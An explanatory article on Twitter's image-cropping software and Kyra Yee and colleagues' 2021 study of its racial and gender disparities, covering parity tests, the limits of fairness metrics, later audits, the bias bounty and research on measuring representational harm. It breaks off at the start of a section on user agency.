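# Kyra Yee on the limits of fairness metrics and the value of user agency: the Twitter image-cropping case

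## How Twitter cropped photos and what the 2021 study measured

From 2018 to 2021, Twitter (now X) used machine learning to choose which part of a photo to show in the timeline, the scrolling list of posts on the app's main page. In September 2020, users found pairs of portraits in which the software kept showing the white face and cutting out the Black one, and the company promised to investigate. Three employees, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, published a study of the software in 2021, *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They measured racial and gender gaps in what the software selected, but argued that such measurements are not enough on their own to find the harm a crop can do, and that people should control how their own pictures appear.

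Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra contributed equally to the study. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META). According to Twitter's *Introducing responsible machine learning initiative*, the team's engineers, researchers and data scientists looked for unintended harms in the company's algorithms. Mishra worked in a separate group, Content Understanding Research.

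### From a photo to a preview

People have been able to post photos directly on Twitter since 2011, and by 2018 they were uploading millions a day, in many shapes and sizes. Twitter cropped them to keep pictures in the timeline a consistent size and fit more tweets on the screen, its engineers wrote in *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* in January 2018. The usual preview was a 16:9 rectangle, according to *Who gets previewed?* (2020), a post on Masters of Media, a University of Amsterdam blog. If a photo is three times as tall as it is wide, a 16:9 preview that keeps the full width shows less than a fifth of the height. Readers could click through to the whole picture, but those who didn't know about the cropping might think the preview was the whole picture.

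Until 2018 the software cropped around the most prominent face or, if it found none, the middle of the picture. It missed some faces and sometimes detected faces where there were none. The replacement used saliency, which is how likely people are to look at a given part of an image. Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers and have found that people look mostly at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. A neural network trained on these recordings can predict saliency for new pictures. The best networks were too slow for Twitter's volume of uploads, so the engineers trained a smaller one to imitate them and removed the parts that used a lot of computation but added little accuracy.

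Yee and colleagues describe what happened to each photo after that:

1. The software laid a grid of points over the photo and predicted a saliency score for each point.
2. It picked the point with the highest score, the focal point, and passed its position to a cropping routine along with the shape of the preview. Different devices need different shapes, so it repeated this for each one.
3. The routine checked whether the left and right halves of the saliency map nearly matched. (It shrank the map to a 10-by-10 grid, took the 95th percentile of the differences between the halves, and compared that with a fixed threshold.) If they matched, it cut around the centre of the photo.
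4. If they did not match, it trimmed either the width or the height, never both, so that the focal point stayed inside the preview.

Except in the symmetric case, the crop depends only on the highest-scoring point, so a second face that scores slightly lower has no influence on it. Yee and her coauthors call this effect argmax bias.

### The complaints of September 2020

Colin Madland, a university manager in Vancouver, was trying to work out why Zoom kept erasing a Black colleague's head. When he posted pictures of the problem on Twitter, the mobile preview showed only his own face, even after he swapped their positions, the BBC reported in *Twitter investigates racial bias in image previews*. Other users then tested other pairs of faces. In the best-known test, the preview showed the Republican senator Mitch McConnell and left out Barack Obama.

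These experiments could not prove much. Two portraits differ in many ways besides the person's race, and any of those differences might affect the score. Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, found that editing out Madland's facial hair and glasses seemed to correct the preview. The German broadcaster DW reported that users who tried other pictures got mixed results. One person ran 92 trials with faces from a research database, but Yee and colleagues considered that too few to show whether the software systematically favoured lighter skin.

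Their paper sorts the worries about cropping into three:

- When a photo shows a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, the software may favour the lighter-skinned one. The same question arises for men and women.
- Some crops show a woman's body and cut off her head. The authors connect this with the male gaze, the depiction of women as sexual objects for a male viewer.
- The person who posts the picture has no say in the crop, which may give the post a meaning that person never intended.

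User experiments are relevant to the first two. The third is a complaint about who chooses the crop, so it applies whichever part of the picture the software selects.

### Two kinds of harm

The authors use a 2017 distinction between allocative and representational harms to explain what is wrong with a bad crop. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew it in a conference paper that Crawford lists as *The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning*. The survey *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits the four with the first discussion of allocative harm in the field.

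Allocative harm comes from withholding a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan. In a December 2017 keynote to machine-learning researchers, reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford gave the hypothetical case of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm comes from depicting a group in a way that reinforces its lower standing, for example by stereotyping it, demeaning it or leaving it out. Crawford's example was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. On Crawford's account, this kind of harm occurs "regardless of whether resources are being withheld".

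The two can be linked. Crawford cited the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up ads for criminal background checks. The association is demeaning in itself, and an employer who sees such an ad may reject the applicant.

It is harder to tell who suffers a representational harm than who is harmed by a refused mortgage. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), including Barocas and Wallach, argue that such harms concern the standing of a social group and so affect all its members, whether or not they appear in the picture. Researchers still use both terms. A 2025 review, *Measuring What Matters*, counted 198 published measures relevant to allocative harm and 104 relevant to representational harm.

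Cropping a photo rarely deprives anyone of a job directly, so the harms in this case are mainly representational. Regularly cropping Black people out of shared pictures would under-represent them. Yee and colleagues class crops that show women's bodies without their heads as stereotyping.

### The parity test

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a system treats different groups of people. There are many, and they conflict. For the question of who gets cropped out, the authors chose demographic parity: when a photo shows one person from each of two groups, each group should be chosen equally often. They reasoned that roughly equal rates would reduce the harm of under-representation. On their definition, the software lacks parity for group *a* with respect to group *b* if

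$$\frac{P(R=1\mid A=a)}{P(R=1\mid A=b)} \le 1-\epsilon$$

Here *A* is a person's group, and *R* = 1 means that the most salient point in the picture falls on that person. The numerator is therefore the chance that the software picks the person from group *a*, and the denominator is the chance that it picks the person from group *b*. Perfect parity gives a ratio of 1. The term ε is the amount of inequality that whoever applies the test will tolerate.

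The pictures came from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. Yee's team collected photos of celebrities whose gender and ethnic group Wikidata records, left out anything from before 1950 to avoid black-and-white images, and merged the ethnic labels into the broader categories of the US census. Four groups were large enough to use: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The smallest had 213 pictures and the largest 1,348.

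Four groups make six pairs. For each pair, the researchers picked one picture at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the saliency model on the combined image and noted which picture contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the blog post that accompanied the study, gave the main results as differences from parity: 8% in favour of women over men, 4% in favour of white people over Black people, 7% for white women over Black women and 2% for white men over Black men. Parity means each group has a 50% chance of being picked, so "8%" means eight percentage points from 50. The software picked the woman 58% of the time and the man 42%, a gap of 16 percentage points.

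Put through the formula, with men as group *a* and women as group *b*, the result is

$$\frac{0.42}{0.58} \approx 0.72$$

For every 100 times the software chose a woman, it chose a man about 72 times. The other comparisons work the same way:

| Comparison (favoured group first) | Points from 50% | Split | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8 | 58 to 42 | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 4 | 54 to 46 | 0.85 |
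| White women and Black women | 7 | 57 to 43 | 0.75 |
| White men and Black men | 2 | 52 to 48 | 0.92 |

The software's result of 0.85 in the overall race comparison fails if the slack, ε, is 0.1 and passes if it is 0.2. The gender comparison fails at both values. The widest gap was between white women and Black men, at 63.5 to 36.5.

Users who suspected that the software favored white faces were right, though the preference was on average much weaker than the viral examples suggested. According to Twitter, people had also reported cases in which the software chose men over women, but across thousands of pairs it clearly favored women.

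The racial gap is more fragile than the gender gap. When Yee and colleagues scored each picture separately and then compared the top scores, the preference for women remained. But among men the racial preference flipped to favour Black faces, and among women the preference for white faces shrank. A face's surroundings evidently affect the result. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and in an informal experiment the researchers mention, which used a plain white background, the software favoured Black faces. They call the contrast explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity even if correct.

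The complaint was about skin tone, but the test used racial labels, and people with the same label can have very different skin tones. The test also recorded only which picture contained the focal point, the point with the highest score. It did not carry out the crop, so it did not measure how often the other person would have been cut from the preview.

### Why an earlier test could have missed it

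Twitter had tested for this kind of bias before, and its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (1 October 2020) described the initial analysis. Staff put two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face had the highest saliency score. They ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female). The company wrote that its analyses to date "haven't shown racial or gender bias".

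Two hundred trials sounds like plenty, but chance alone moves the result a good deal. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* after *n* trials, which Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, also used for their outside audit, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the software has no preference, *p* is 0.5. Then

$$n=200:\quad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200}}\approx 0.069 \qquad\qquad n=10{,}000:\quad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0098$$

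The margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 trials and about 1 point with 10,000. If the software chose white faces 54% of the time, it would choose them in 108 of 200 trials on average, and an unbiased system could easily produce that result by chance. A test of that size would detect a 4-point bias only about one time in five, and would miss even the 8-point bias towards women more than a third of the time. It was fair to report that such a test found no bias, but the result was very weak evidence that there was none.

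The 1-point margin in the larger test accounts only for chance in drawing from a fixed set of celebrity photos, not for how those photos were chosen. The smallest group had only 213 pictures, so each appeared about 47 times in 10,000 draws. Results may differ for the pictures that people post on Twitter.

The calculation shows that the first test could have missed the gaps found in 2021, but not that it did, because the two tests compared different groups and probably used different kinds of picture. Yee and colleagues also tested a sample of Asian celebrities, too small to include in their main results, and found that the software selected them over white celebrities about 60% of the time. A test with 200 trials would detect a preference that large about 80% of the time, yet Twitter had reported no bias in its own comparison of white and Asian faces. The number of trials is therefore unlikely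 to fully explain why the results differed, and the choice of photographs probably accounts for some of the difference.

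## Why Yee and her co-authors say fairness metrics are not enough

Yee and colleagues argue that people would have reason to object to Twitter's software even if it met demographic parity exactly. A larger sample or a better choice of photographs would show more accurately how far the software departed from parity, but would not answer these objections. Their paper gives four reasons, some of which count only against demographic parity and others against any metric that compares groups.

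### A crop's meaning depends on the picture

Sometimes a photo shows two people, one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned, but the preview has room for only one of them. Yee and her colleagues point out that viewers may read the crop differently if the two are software engineers than if they are criminals. Showing only the lighter-skinned engineer fits an old assumption about who works in technology, and showing only the darker-skinned criminal fits one about who commits crimes.

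Some invented numbers show how a parity test can miss this. Suppose the software crops 500 photos of engineers and 500 photos of criminals, and each photo shows one person from each group:

| Photos (invented numbers) | Crop shows lighter-skinned person | Crop shows darker-skinned person |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of engineers | 400 | 100 |
| 500 of criminals | 100 | 400 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The software picks each group 500 times, so the parity ratio is 500/500 = 1, a perfect score. But in 800 of the 1,000 photos, the crop fits a stereotype.

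An analyst who suspected this could calculate the ratio separately for each kind of photo. Among the engineers it is 100/400 = 0.25, which fails any reasonable test. Demographic parity therefore misses the problem when all the photos are combined, but a finer metric would catch it. However, the analyst would have to think of the right categories in advance, which is difficult because people post photos of protests, funerals, arrests and prize-givings, in countries with different histories. It is also unclear what the target should be. Equal exposure seems fair for two engineers, but if the photo shows two suspects, being left out of the preview may be an advantage.

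Yee and her co-authors support this argument with scholarship on race and images, much of it Black feminist. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins uses the term "controlling images" for stock figures such as the mammy (a devoted servant), the welfare recipient and the Jezebel (a sexually voracious woman). She argues that they make Black women's low position look natural and so help keep them in it. On this view, a stereotyped picture does harm by repeating a familiar one, and counting how often each group appears will not reveal that harm.

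Being visible is not always a benefit, either. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2008), Jennifer Nash contrasts pornography, which over-represents and hypersexualises Black women, with the canon of Western art, which lacks Black female nudes. More pictures might be an improvement in museums but do further harm in pornography, so a single measure of Black women's visibility would mean very little. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin describes a similar pattern in technology. Commercial facial recognition has been less accurate for darker-skinned women, yet US authorities routinely use it to watch communities of colour.

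Judith Butler coined the phrase "racially saturated field of visibility" to describe how viewers saw the 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. As Yee and colleagues recount, selective editing and jurors' racism turned the video into evidence against King. If viewers can read a video that way, they can also give a crop a meaning that the saliency scores would not predict.

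### Harm without a gap between groups

Yee and her colleagues also tested the complaint that the software cropped women's photos to their bodies. They randomly selected 100 photos of men and 100 of women from the celebrity pictures. Each photo had to be at least 1.25 times as tall as it was wide, which made it more likely to show a whole body. It also had to have more than one distinct region of high saliency, so that the crop could land somewhere other than the face.

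For either gender, at most 3 crops in 100 missed the head. In those cases, the model scored something like a jersey number or a badge highest. The researchers repeated the test on ten photos per gender with exposed skin, such as bare chests and low-cut tops, and the high scores were again on heads or jerseys. A spot check with another publicly available saliency model gave the same result.

Twitter reported that it found no evidence of "objectification bias". Yee and her co-authors are more cautious and rightly call the analysis preliminary. Three cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 8.5%. The follow-up with exposed skin was much too small to rule out a problem. If the software cropped to bare skin in one such photo out of ten, a sample of ten would contain no example about a third of the time. The photos were also of celebrities, and Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later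 found many male-gaze crops in other pictures.

Yee and her co-authors' argument does not depend on the rate. The software could miss the head in 3% of men's photos and 3% of women's, a ratio of exactly 1, and still do more harm to women. A person scrolling through the timeline sees a woman's torso without her head and cannot tell that the software picked out the number on her shirt. Because women's bodies have long been treated as sexual objects, viewers may see the crop as sexual. They are much less likely to see the same crop of a male footballer that way. Yee and her co-authors add that the risk varies with context, so not every such crop is demeaning.

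Yee and her co-authors also argue that mistakenly removing a positive picture of a marginalised group does more harm, because there are often few others to make up for it. Some groups can therefore be harmed more than others even when these mistakes happen to every group at the same rate.

This objection applies to any metric that only compares how often the software does something to each group, but not to every use of numbers. A plain count of headless crops would reveal the problem, and Yee and her co-authors used a count of that kind in their own test. But someone still has to decide which crops are demeaning and how much each one matters.

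### A loss that falls on everyone equally

When Twitter cropped photos automatically, the people who posted them had no say in the result. If nobody in any group can choose their own crop, the gap between groups is zero, just as it would be if everyone had full control, so metrics that compare groups can't be used to distinguish the two situations. Twitter accepted the point in its blog post, saying it would still be concerned about people's inability to represent themselves even under "perfect equality" between groups.

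*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) draws a comparison with employment law that helps explain why a loss can be wrong even when it affects all groups equally. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so the wrong lies in how the employer reached the decision. Similarly, a poster and a piece of software might choose the same crop, and a metric based only on outcomes would treat the two cases alike. Researchers could still measure the loss of control, for instance by surveying users, but the survey would have to record how much control people have as well as how that control differs between groups.

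It is less obvious why losing control of a crop should count as a representational harm, since a badly framed photo of someone's lunch is annoying but doesn't hurt any group's standing. Yee and her co-authors rely on Collins, who sees self-representation as an essential tool for breaking down stereotypes. Software that decides how people appear limits their ability to represent themselves. The argument is therefore strongest for people who face damaging stereotypes and weaker as a complaint on behalf of everyone, because all users lose the same choice but some need it more.

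In their background section, Yee and colleagues also report Nash's caution that self-representation has serious limits because viewers bring their racial assumptions to whatever they see. A woman who chooses her own crop still cannot control how strangers interpret it. This is a reason to doubt that user control would remove representational harm, but it does not make the parity test sufficient.

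### Whether there is a best crop

Saliency cropping is based on the assumption that every photo has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that eye-tracking data can predict it. A parity test does not strictly need this assumption, since an analyst could run the same test on random crops. Yee and her colleagues object that discussing cropping purely in terms of parity leaves the assumption unquestioned, which they call an example of the "framing trap".

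The term comes from Selbst and colleagues, who define it as a failure to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The developer may guarantee that the tool's recommendations differ by race by no more than a certain percentage. But judges make the decisions, and they do not always follow the tool.

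Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool recommends releasing 60 of every 100 Black defendants and 60 of every 100 white defendants. The judge follows every recommendation to release a white defendant but detains 15 of the 60 Black defendants. The tool's recommendations have perfect parity, but the court releases 45 of every 100 Black defendants and 60 of every 100 white defendants.

Twitter's parity test covered only how the model chose a photo's focal point. It left out the person who posted the photo, the people who saw the preview, and the company's decision to automate cropping.

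Yee and her co-authors question that decision using an idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2021 essay *Mobilising the Intellectual Resources of the Arts and Humanities*. Vallor writes that nobody would define painting as covering a canvas with the "optimal" colour, or reduce music to a search for one optimal note. Vallor is arguing against the belief that a single scale can rank all the things people value, and the essay does not discuss cropping. But the argument also applies to photos that people post to express something. A parent who photographs a child holding up a drawing may care most about the drawing, even if most people look first at the face.

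The analogy is imperfect because a preview has a practical purpose, and some crops serve it badly by almost anyone's standard, such as one that shows an empty patch of wall. For many photos, several different crops would work. Yee and her colleagues accept that automatic cropping may be more suitable where the content is less sensitive, the audience is smaller and the photos are less varied. They consider Twitter a poor place for it because people discuss social issues there and millions may see a mistake.

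This objection applies not just to demographic parity but to any metric, including ordinary accuracy, that people use to score the software's choices without asking whether software should be choosing. Selbst and colleagues' term "solutionism trap", the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology, may fit the objection even better than "framing trap". Developers who escape the framing trap might still build a more elaborate model that takes account of posters and viewers, whereas avoiding the solutionism trap means considering whether to have a model at all.

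### How strong the claim is

In their conclusion, Yee and colleagues call fairness metrics "insufficient on their own" for revealing the possible harms of automatic cropping. In the abstract, they say the same of quantitative analysis in general. They also describe representational harm as "difficult to quantify", which is weaker than calling it impossible to quantify. Their strongest claim is that formal fairness metrics are "unable to capture" the historical and cultural meaning of images on social media. Even this claim allows that the harm could be measured in other ways, such as by asking viewers how they interpret a crop.

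The four reasons support the narrower version of the claim better than the broader one. They show that software can do harm even when a comparison between groups finds no disparity, but they don't show that surveys or counts of demeaning crops, which are also quantitative, can miss harm in the same way. The words "on their own" matter because surveys and counts also depend on someone's judgment about what to ask and what to count.

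Yee and her co-authors still treat demographic parity as a "useful signal" of systematic differences in treatment. They want researchers to combine parity tests with qualitative methods, including user studies that focus on people from marginalised communities, and they want designers to work more closely with machine-learning staff. Their own qualitative work was a critique that drew on published scholarship, and they left user studies for later.

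Yee and her co-authors also recommend starting from harms instead of bias, which requires an analyst to consider who might suffer from a crop and why. While an analyst who looks only for bias can stop once the ratio reaches 1, this approach may lead them to notice a photo that cuts off the head of a woman in a numbered jersey, even when men's photos are cropped the same way.

Yee continued to use quantitative measures. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), which Yee co-authored, measured inequality in recommendation systems by the share of views that goes to the top 1% of users. This measure doesn't require sorting users into demographic groups. The paper says openly that the measure rests on the value judgment that it is unfair for a few people to get most of the views.

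Another study from that year is more similar to the cropping case. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited the model that Twitter used to keep borderline-abusive English tweets out of recommendations. They treated the model's false alarms about marginalised groups' speech as a representational harm. They trained a simple second model to find words that predicted false alarms, without choosing demographic groups in advance, and then read through the 350 strongest predictors. These included identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim" and reclaimed slurs.

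The researchers then tested how well the abuse model handled tweets containing each word. One score measured how reliably the model rated harmless tweets with the word below abusive tweets without it, with 1 being perfect. After they added about 46,000 tweets to the training data, the gap in this score between the best and worst words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. They described the fairness improvements as minimal, wrote that technical fixes are not "a silver bullet", and called for regular audits, channels for community feedback and more user controls.

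## Can representational harm be measured after all?

Yee and colleagues found that Twitter's cropping software missed the head in at most 3 photos out of 100. Prabhu and colleagues ran the same software on a different set of photos and judged that 138 of 336 crops, or 41%, resembled the male gaze. Their audit is the best evidence that a simple count can reveal a representational harm if researchers choose the right photos.

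### Why one test found 3% and another 41%

Prabhu and colleagues started with pictures on Twitter that the software had already cropped in this way. They noticed that these were tall, full-body shots from red-carpet events such as the Emmys and the ESPYs (an American sports awards show), with logos all over the backdrop. The researchers traced pictures of this kind to Walt Disney Television's account on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and volunteers helped them pick out photos of women from seven event albums. Each photo had to be at least 1.25 times as tall as it was wide and show the woman's whole body in front of logos, and she had to be knowingly posing in public. The researchers cropped every photo to roughly 16:9 and labelled the results by hand.

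The 95% interval around their 41% runs from 36% to 46%, but the albums ranged from 19% for one Emmys event to 79% for one of the ESPYs. In the bad crops, the highest-scoring point was on a logo or something the woman was wearing. Sometimes the logo happened to be near her head, so the crop looked normal. Yee and colleagues had traced their own few cases to similar details.

The two rates can both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of tall photos of women come from red carpets and the software crops 41% of those badly, but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then

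$$0.05\times 0.41+0.95\times 0.01\approx 0.03$$

A random sample of 100 photos would contain about five from red carpets and perhaps two bad crops among those, too few for anyone to notice that red carpets were a problem. Prabhu and colleagues noticed because they had looked at examples from Twitter before choosing their sample. Because they chose it this way, their 41% is a poor estimate of how common such crops were on Twitter as a whole.

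All 336 photos showed women, so the audit has no rate for men and can't give a parity ratio. It therefore doesn't clearly support either side. It is evidence that this kind of harm can be measured, but the measure was a count of crops that people had judged one by one, and Yee and colleagues had said only that fairness metrics were not enough on their own.

The count was also useful for comparing products. Google's cropping tool kept the whole face in all but three of the photos, and Apple's saliency model, combined with Twitter's cropping rule, never produced a male-gaze crop. Prabhu and colleagues tried only seven albums and one crop shape, so they warn against concluding that those systems are better.

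### How far the results move with the test

In the same audit, Prabhu and colleagues also tested race and gender. They took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection of standardised photos whose subjects stated their own race and gender. They put one face at the top of a very tall image and another at the bottom, with white space between them, to match the viral picture of Obama and McConnell. The preview had room for only one face. They made 500 such images for each of the six pairs of groups.

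Twitter's software chose the white woman over the Black woman in 409 of 500 images. The table compares this result with the celebrity test by Yee and colleagues and with the auditors' results from Apple's model on the same portraits.

| How often the software chose the white person | Twitter's model, celebrity photos | Twitter's model, database portraits | Apple's model, database portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
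| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 82% | 21% |
| White man and Black man | 52% | 59% | 27% |
| White woman and Black man | 64% | 90% | 22% |

With 500 images, the margin of error on the 82% is about 3 points, so the jump from 57% must be due to something about the pictures or their layout rather than chance. Background colour may be part of the explanation, because Yee and colleagues had suggested that dark backgrounds make light skin stand out, but it is unlikely to be all of it. The informal test that favoured Black faces on a white background used portraits from this same database, yet the auditors' test favoured white faces.

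When Yee and colleagues scaled all their photos to the same height, the results stayed about the same, but scoring the two photos separately reversed the racial preference among men. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the lighting, the background or the proportions of the image could transform the results. They call it "worryingly easy" to push the figures in any direction to fit a predetermined story, and say that their main contribution is the method of testing, not the specific ratios. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. A company that wanted to pass a parity test could try different backgrounds until one gave the result it needed.

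A parity ratio therefore describes the software together with a particular set of pictures and a particular layout. This is a good reason to distrust any single ratio, but it doesn't make representational harm unmeasurable. A test of a lender's software would also give different results for different applicants, and the usual remedy is to test the software on the applicants the lender gets. The equivalent here would be a random sample of the photos people post on Twitter, which neither study had.

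### The 2021 bias bounty

In an interview for Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, Yee called the paper "pretty limited in scope" because it reduced race to Black and white and because "a bunch of other things" might be happening. She wanted people outside the company to be able to submit concerns that her team hadn't thought of.

Twitter tried this in the summer of 2021 with a competition modelled on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. In its announcement, Twitter (2021) shared the saliency model and cropping code again and asked entrants to find harms "beyond what we identified ourselves", using both quantitative and qualitative methods. The week-long competition offered $7,000 in prizes. About 30 entries had arrived by the morning after the deadline, most of them overnight.

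Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the model favoured slim, young, light-skinned and feminine faces. He used a counterfactual approach, checking how the model's output changed when a feature of the picture changed. Other winners found that the software rarely chose people in wheelchairs, favoured English text over Arabic script in memes, and favoured emojis with lighter skin. The second-placed entry found that the model almost never picked someone with white hair in pictures with several faces, according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*.

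Yee and colleagues had already found the preferences for women and for white faces, but they had not tested for age, body shape, wheelchairs, emojis or script. Fairly ordinary methods could detect those biases, but the company had not thought to look for them.

Deciding which harm was worst proved much harder. A security flaw is "pretty black-and-white", Yee told Tech Brew, whereas "different people think different things are harmful". Rumman Chowdhury, who led Yee's team, said the scoring rubric was the toughest part of the job. She said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that plenty of research classified harms, but very little broke them into separate items and put a value on each.

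The rubric gave points for the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to scoring by the number of users, arguing that small groups often suffer the worst harms and that such scoring discourages people from studying, for example, bias against trans people. The organisers eventually added honourable mentions for entries that had important findings but scored too low to win.

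Any such score depends on a value judgment about how much a group's size should count, and better data would not settle that judgment.

### Several measures instead of one

Researchers who specialise in measuring representational harm make a more modest claim than one might expect. Katzman and colleagues reviewed ways of testing software that attaches descriptive tags to images, and sorted them into five kinds. All five have rough counterparts in the cropping case:

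| Kind of measure | What the tester does | Rough counterpart in cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Counts outputs already identified as bad | Counting headless crops on red carpets |
| Distribution | Compares how outputs are spread across groups | The demographic parity test |
| Performance | Compares error rates across groups | Comparing missed heads for men and women |
| Perturbation | Changes the image and watches the output | The winning bounty entry |
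| Internals | Looks inside the model | Checking which region drew the crop |

Katzman and colleagues also distinguish four harms: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, and reifying it, which means treating a social category as a fixed natural fact. Testers can use each kind of measure for each harm. Stereotyping might show up as a tag like "girly", or as lower accuracy in tagging women as doctors. They conclude that no single approach is definitive and recommend using many, which is very close to calling the measures "insufficient on their own".

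Even with a full set of measurements, a developer would still have to decide what to do. For example, removing all gender tags avoids treating gender as something software can see, but it may erase people whose gender matters to the picture, such as suffragists on a march.

In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), Wang, Barocas and colleagues tried to measure these harms in software that writes one-sentence descriptions of photos. To look for stereotyping, they searched the captions for words that the photo did not justify, such as the name of an object that wasn't there or of someone's occupation, which a photo can't usually show. In one dataset, 11,328 of 17,360 captions (65%) contained at least one such word.

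The researchers call this an upper bound, and many of the cases are plainly harmless. Their dictionary treats "street" as a more specific term than "road", so a caption could count as an error for saying "street". To find the cases worth a closer look, they scored each word by how strongly it went with a social group:

$$P(\text{group},\text{word})-P(\text{group})\,P(\text{word})$$

The first term is how often the group and the word occur together, and the second is how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose half the pictures show women and 4% of captions mention a kitchen. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 2% of cases. If they actually occur together in 3%, the score is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, above the researchers' threshold of 0.005. A person then has to decide whether a stereotype explains the mistake.

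Wang and colleagues' count of demeaning words was just as uncertain. In a second dataset, they estimated that 28 of 14,560 captions contained one, but the figure could be anywhere from 7 to 613 depending on how they handled words with several meanings. They also searched for four insults, such as calling Black men "boys", but could do so only because they already knew of them from history or earlier scandals. They write that "numbers never tell the full story" and point out that a dataset with no pictures of some situation can't be used to learn how the software would describe it.

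### What outputs cannot show

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does from the effects this has in the world. They start from a theory of language in which "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, a request, and the cause of somebody passing the salt. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence may stereotype a group, and readers may then think less of that group.

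Corvi and colleagues define a representational harm as the effect of further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. They hold that this can happen as soon as the system produces the output, so trained raters could label sentences without interviewing any readers. Other effects need evidence about people. They argue that a loss of public participation, in which people become less able to take part in public debate, cannot be measured from outputs alone, and suggest studying people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

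Their framework covers only language, but the distinction is useful for photos. Counting headless crops measures what the software does. To find out how the crops affect viewers, researchers could show some people the crop and others the whole photo, then compare their opinions of the woman. The historical meaning that Yee and colleagues say fairness metrics can't capture depends partly on how viewers react, and an experiment could measure some of that.

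Practitioners have had trouble with existing measures of representational harm. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on large language models for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. All 12 had rejected at least one publicly available measure because it didn't suit their needs. They cared most about whether a test measured what it was supposed to and whether it fitted their own product. One participant described getting a number and then having to decide when it "become[s] problematic".

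An earlier short paper on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), reports that six of the 12 interviewees said these harms, unlike other harms, needed context to measure. The sample is small and probably skewed towards people who had run into difficulties. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers and interviewed one of them. They recommend that designers define each harm precisely before building a test for it, and don't conclude that measurement is hopeless.

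Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote all five of these measurement papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, it matters that people who have worked on the problem for years accept so much of what Yee and colleagues say. The two groups differ mainly on what to do about imperfect measures. Twitter could simply stop cropping most photos, but withdrawing automatic image description software would take away a tool that blind people use, so an incomplete test of it is better than none.

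### Knowing which contexts to label

Measuring by context would catch the case of the engineers and the criminals, in which opposite biases cancel out. The statistics are manageable. Suppose an analyst sorts photos by ten occasions, ten occupations and ten countries, which makes 1,000 contexts. Measuring the split in each to within 5 points takes about 385 photos, or 385,000 in total, and people were uploading millions a day. (About 50 of the 1,000 contexts would look biased by chance even if none were, so the analyst would need to check them again.)

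The labels are a bigger problem, because a photo of two people in an office rarely shows whether they are engineers or suspects in a fraud case. Software that guessed might rely on the same stereotypes the analyst was looking for, which is why Wang and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a caption names an occupation.

The analyst also has to think of occupation in the first place. Katzman and colleagues say that identifying every problematic tag or pairing in advance is "likely impossible". Complaints and bounties help, and they led people to red carpets and Arabic memes. Software can also help. Yee's later audit of Twitter's abuse model found problem words without a list of groups, but it relied on knowing which tweets the model had got wrong.

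Crops have no such labels until people judge them, and judging them one at a time might not be enough. A preview looks ordinary whether it shows one of two engineers or one of two criminals. People can see the stereotype only by comparing the two sets of photos, and to do that they must already suspect that occupation matters.

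## The case for user agency and what Twitter changed

Someone who posts a photo of two people in an office usually knows whether they are engineers or suspects in a fraud case. If the poster decides how the photo appears, nobody has to list the sensitive contexts in advance. Yee and colleagues recommend this kind of control, which they call user agency, and the poster's knowledge is only one of their reasons.

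### Why the person posting should choose

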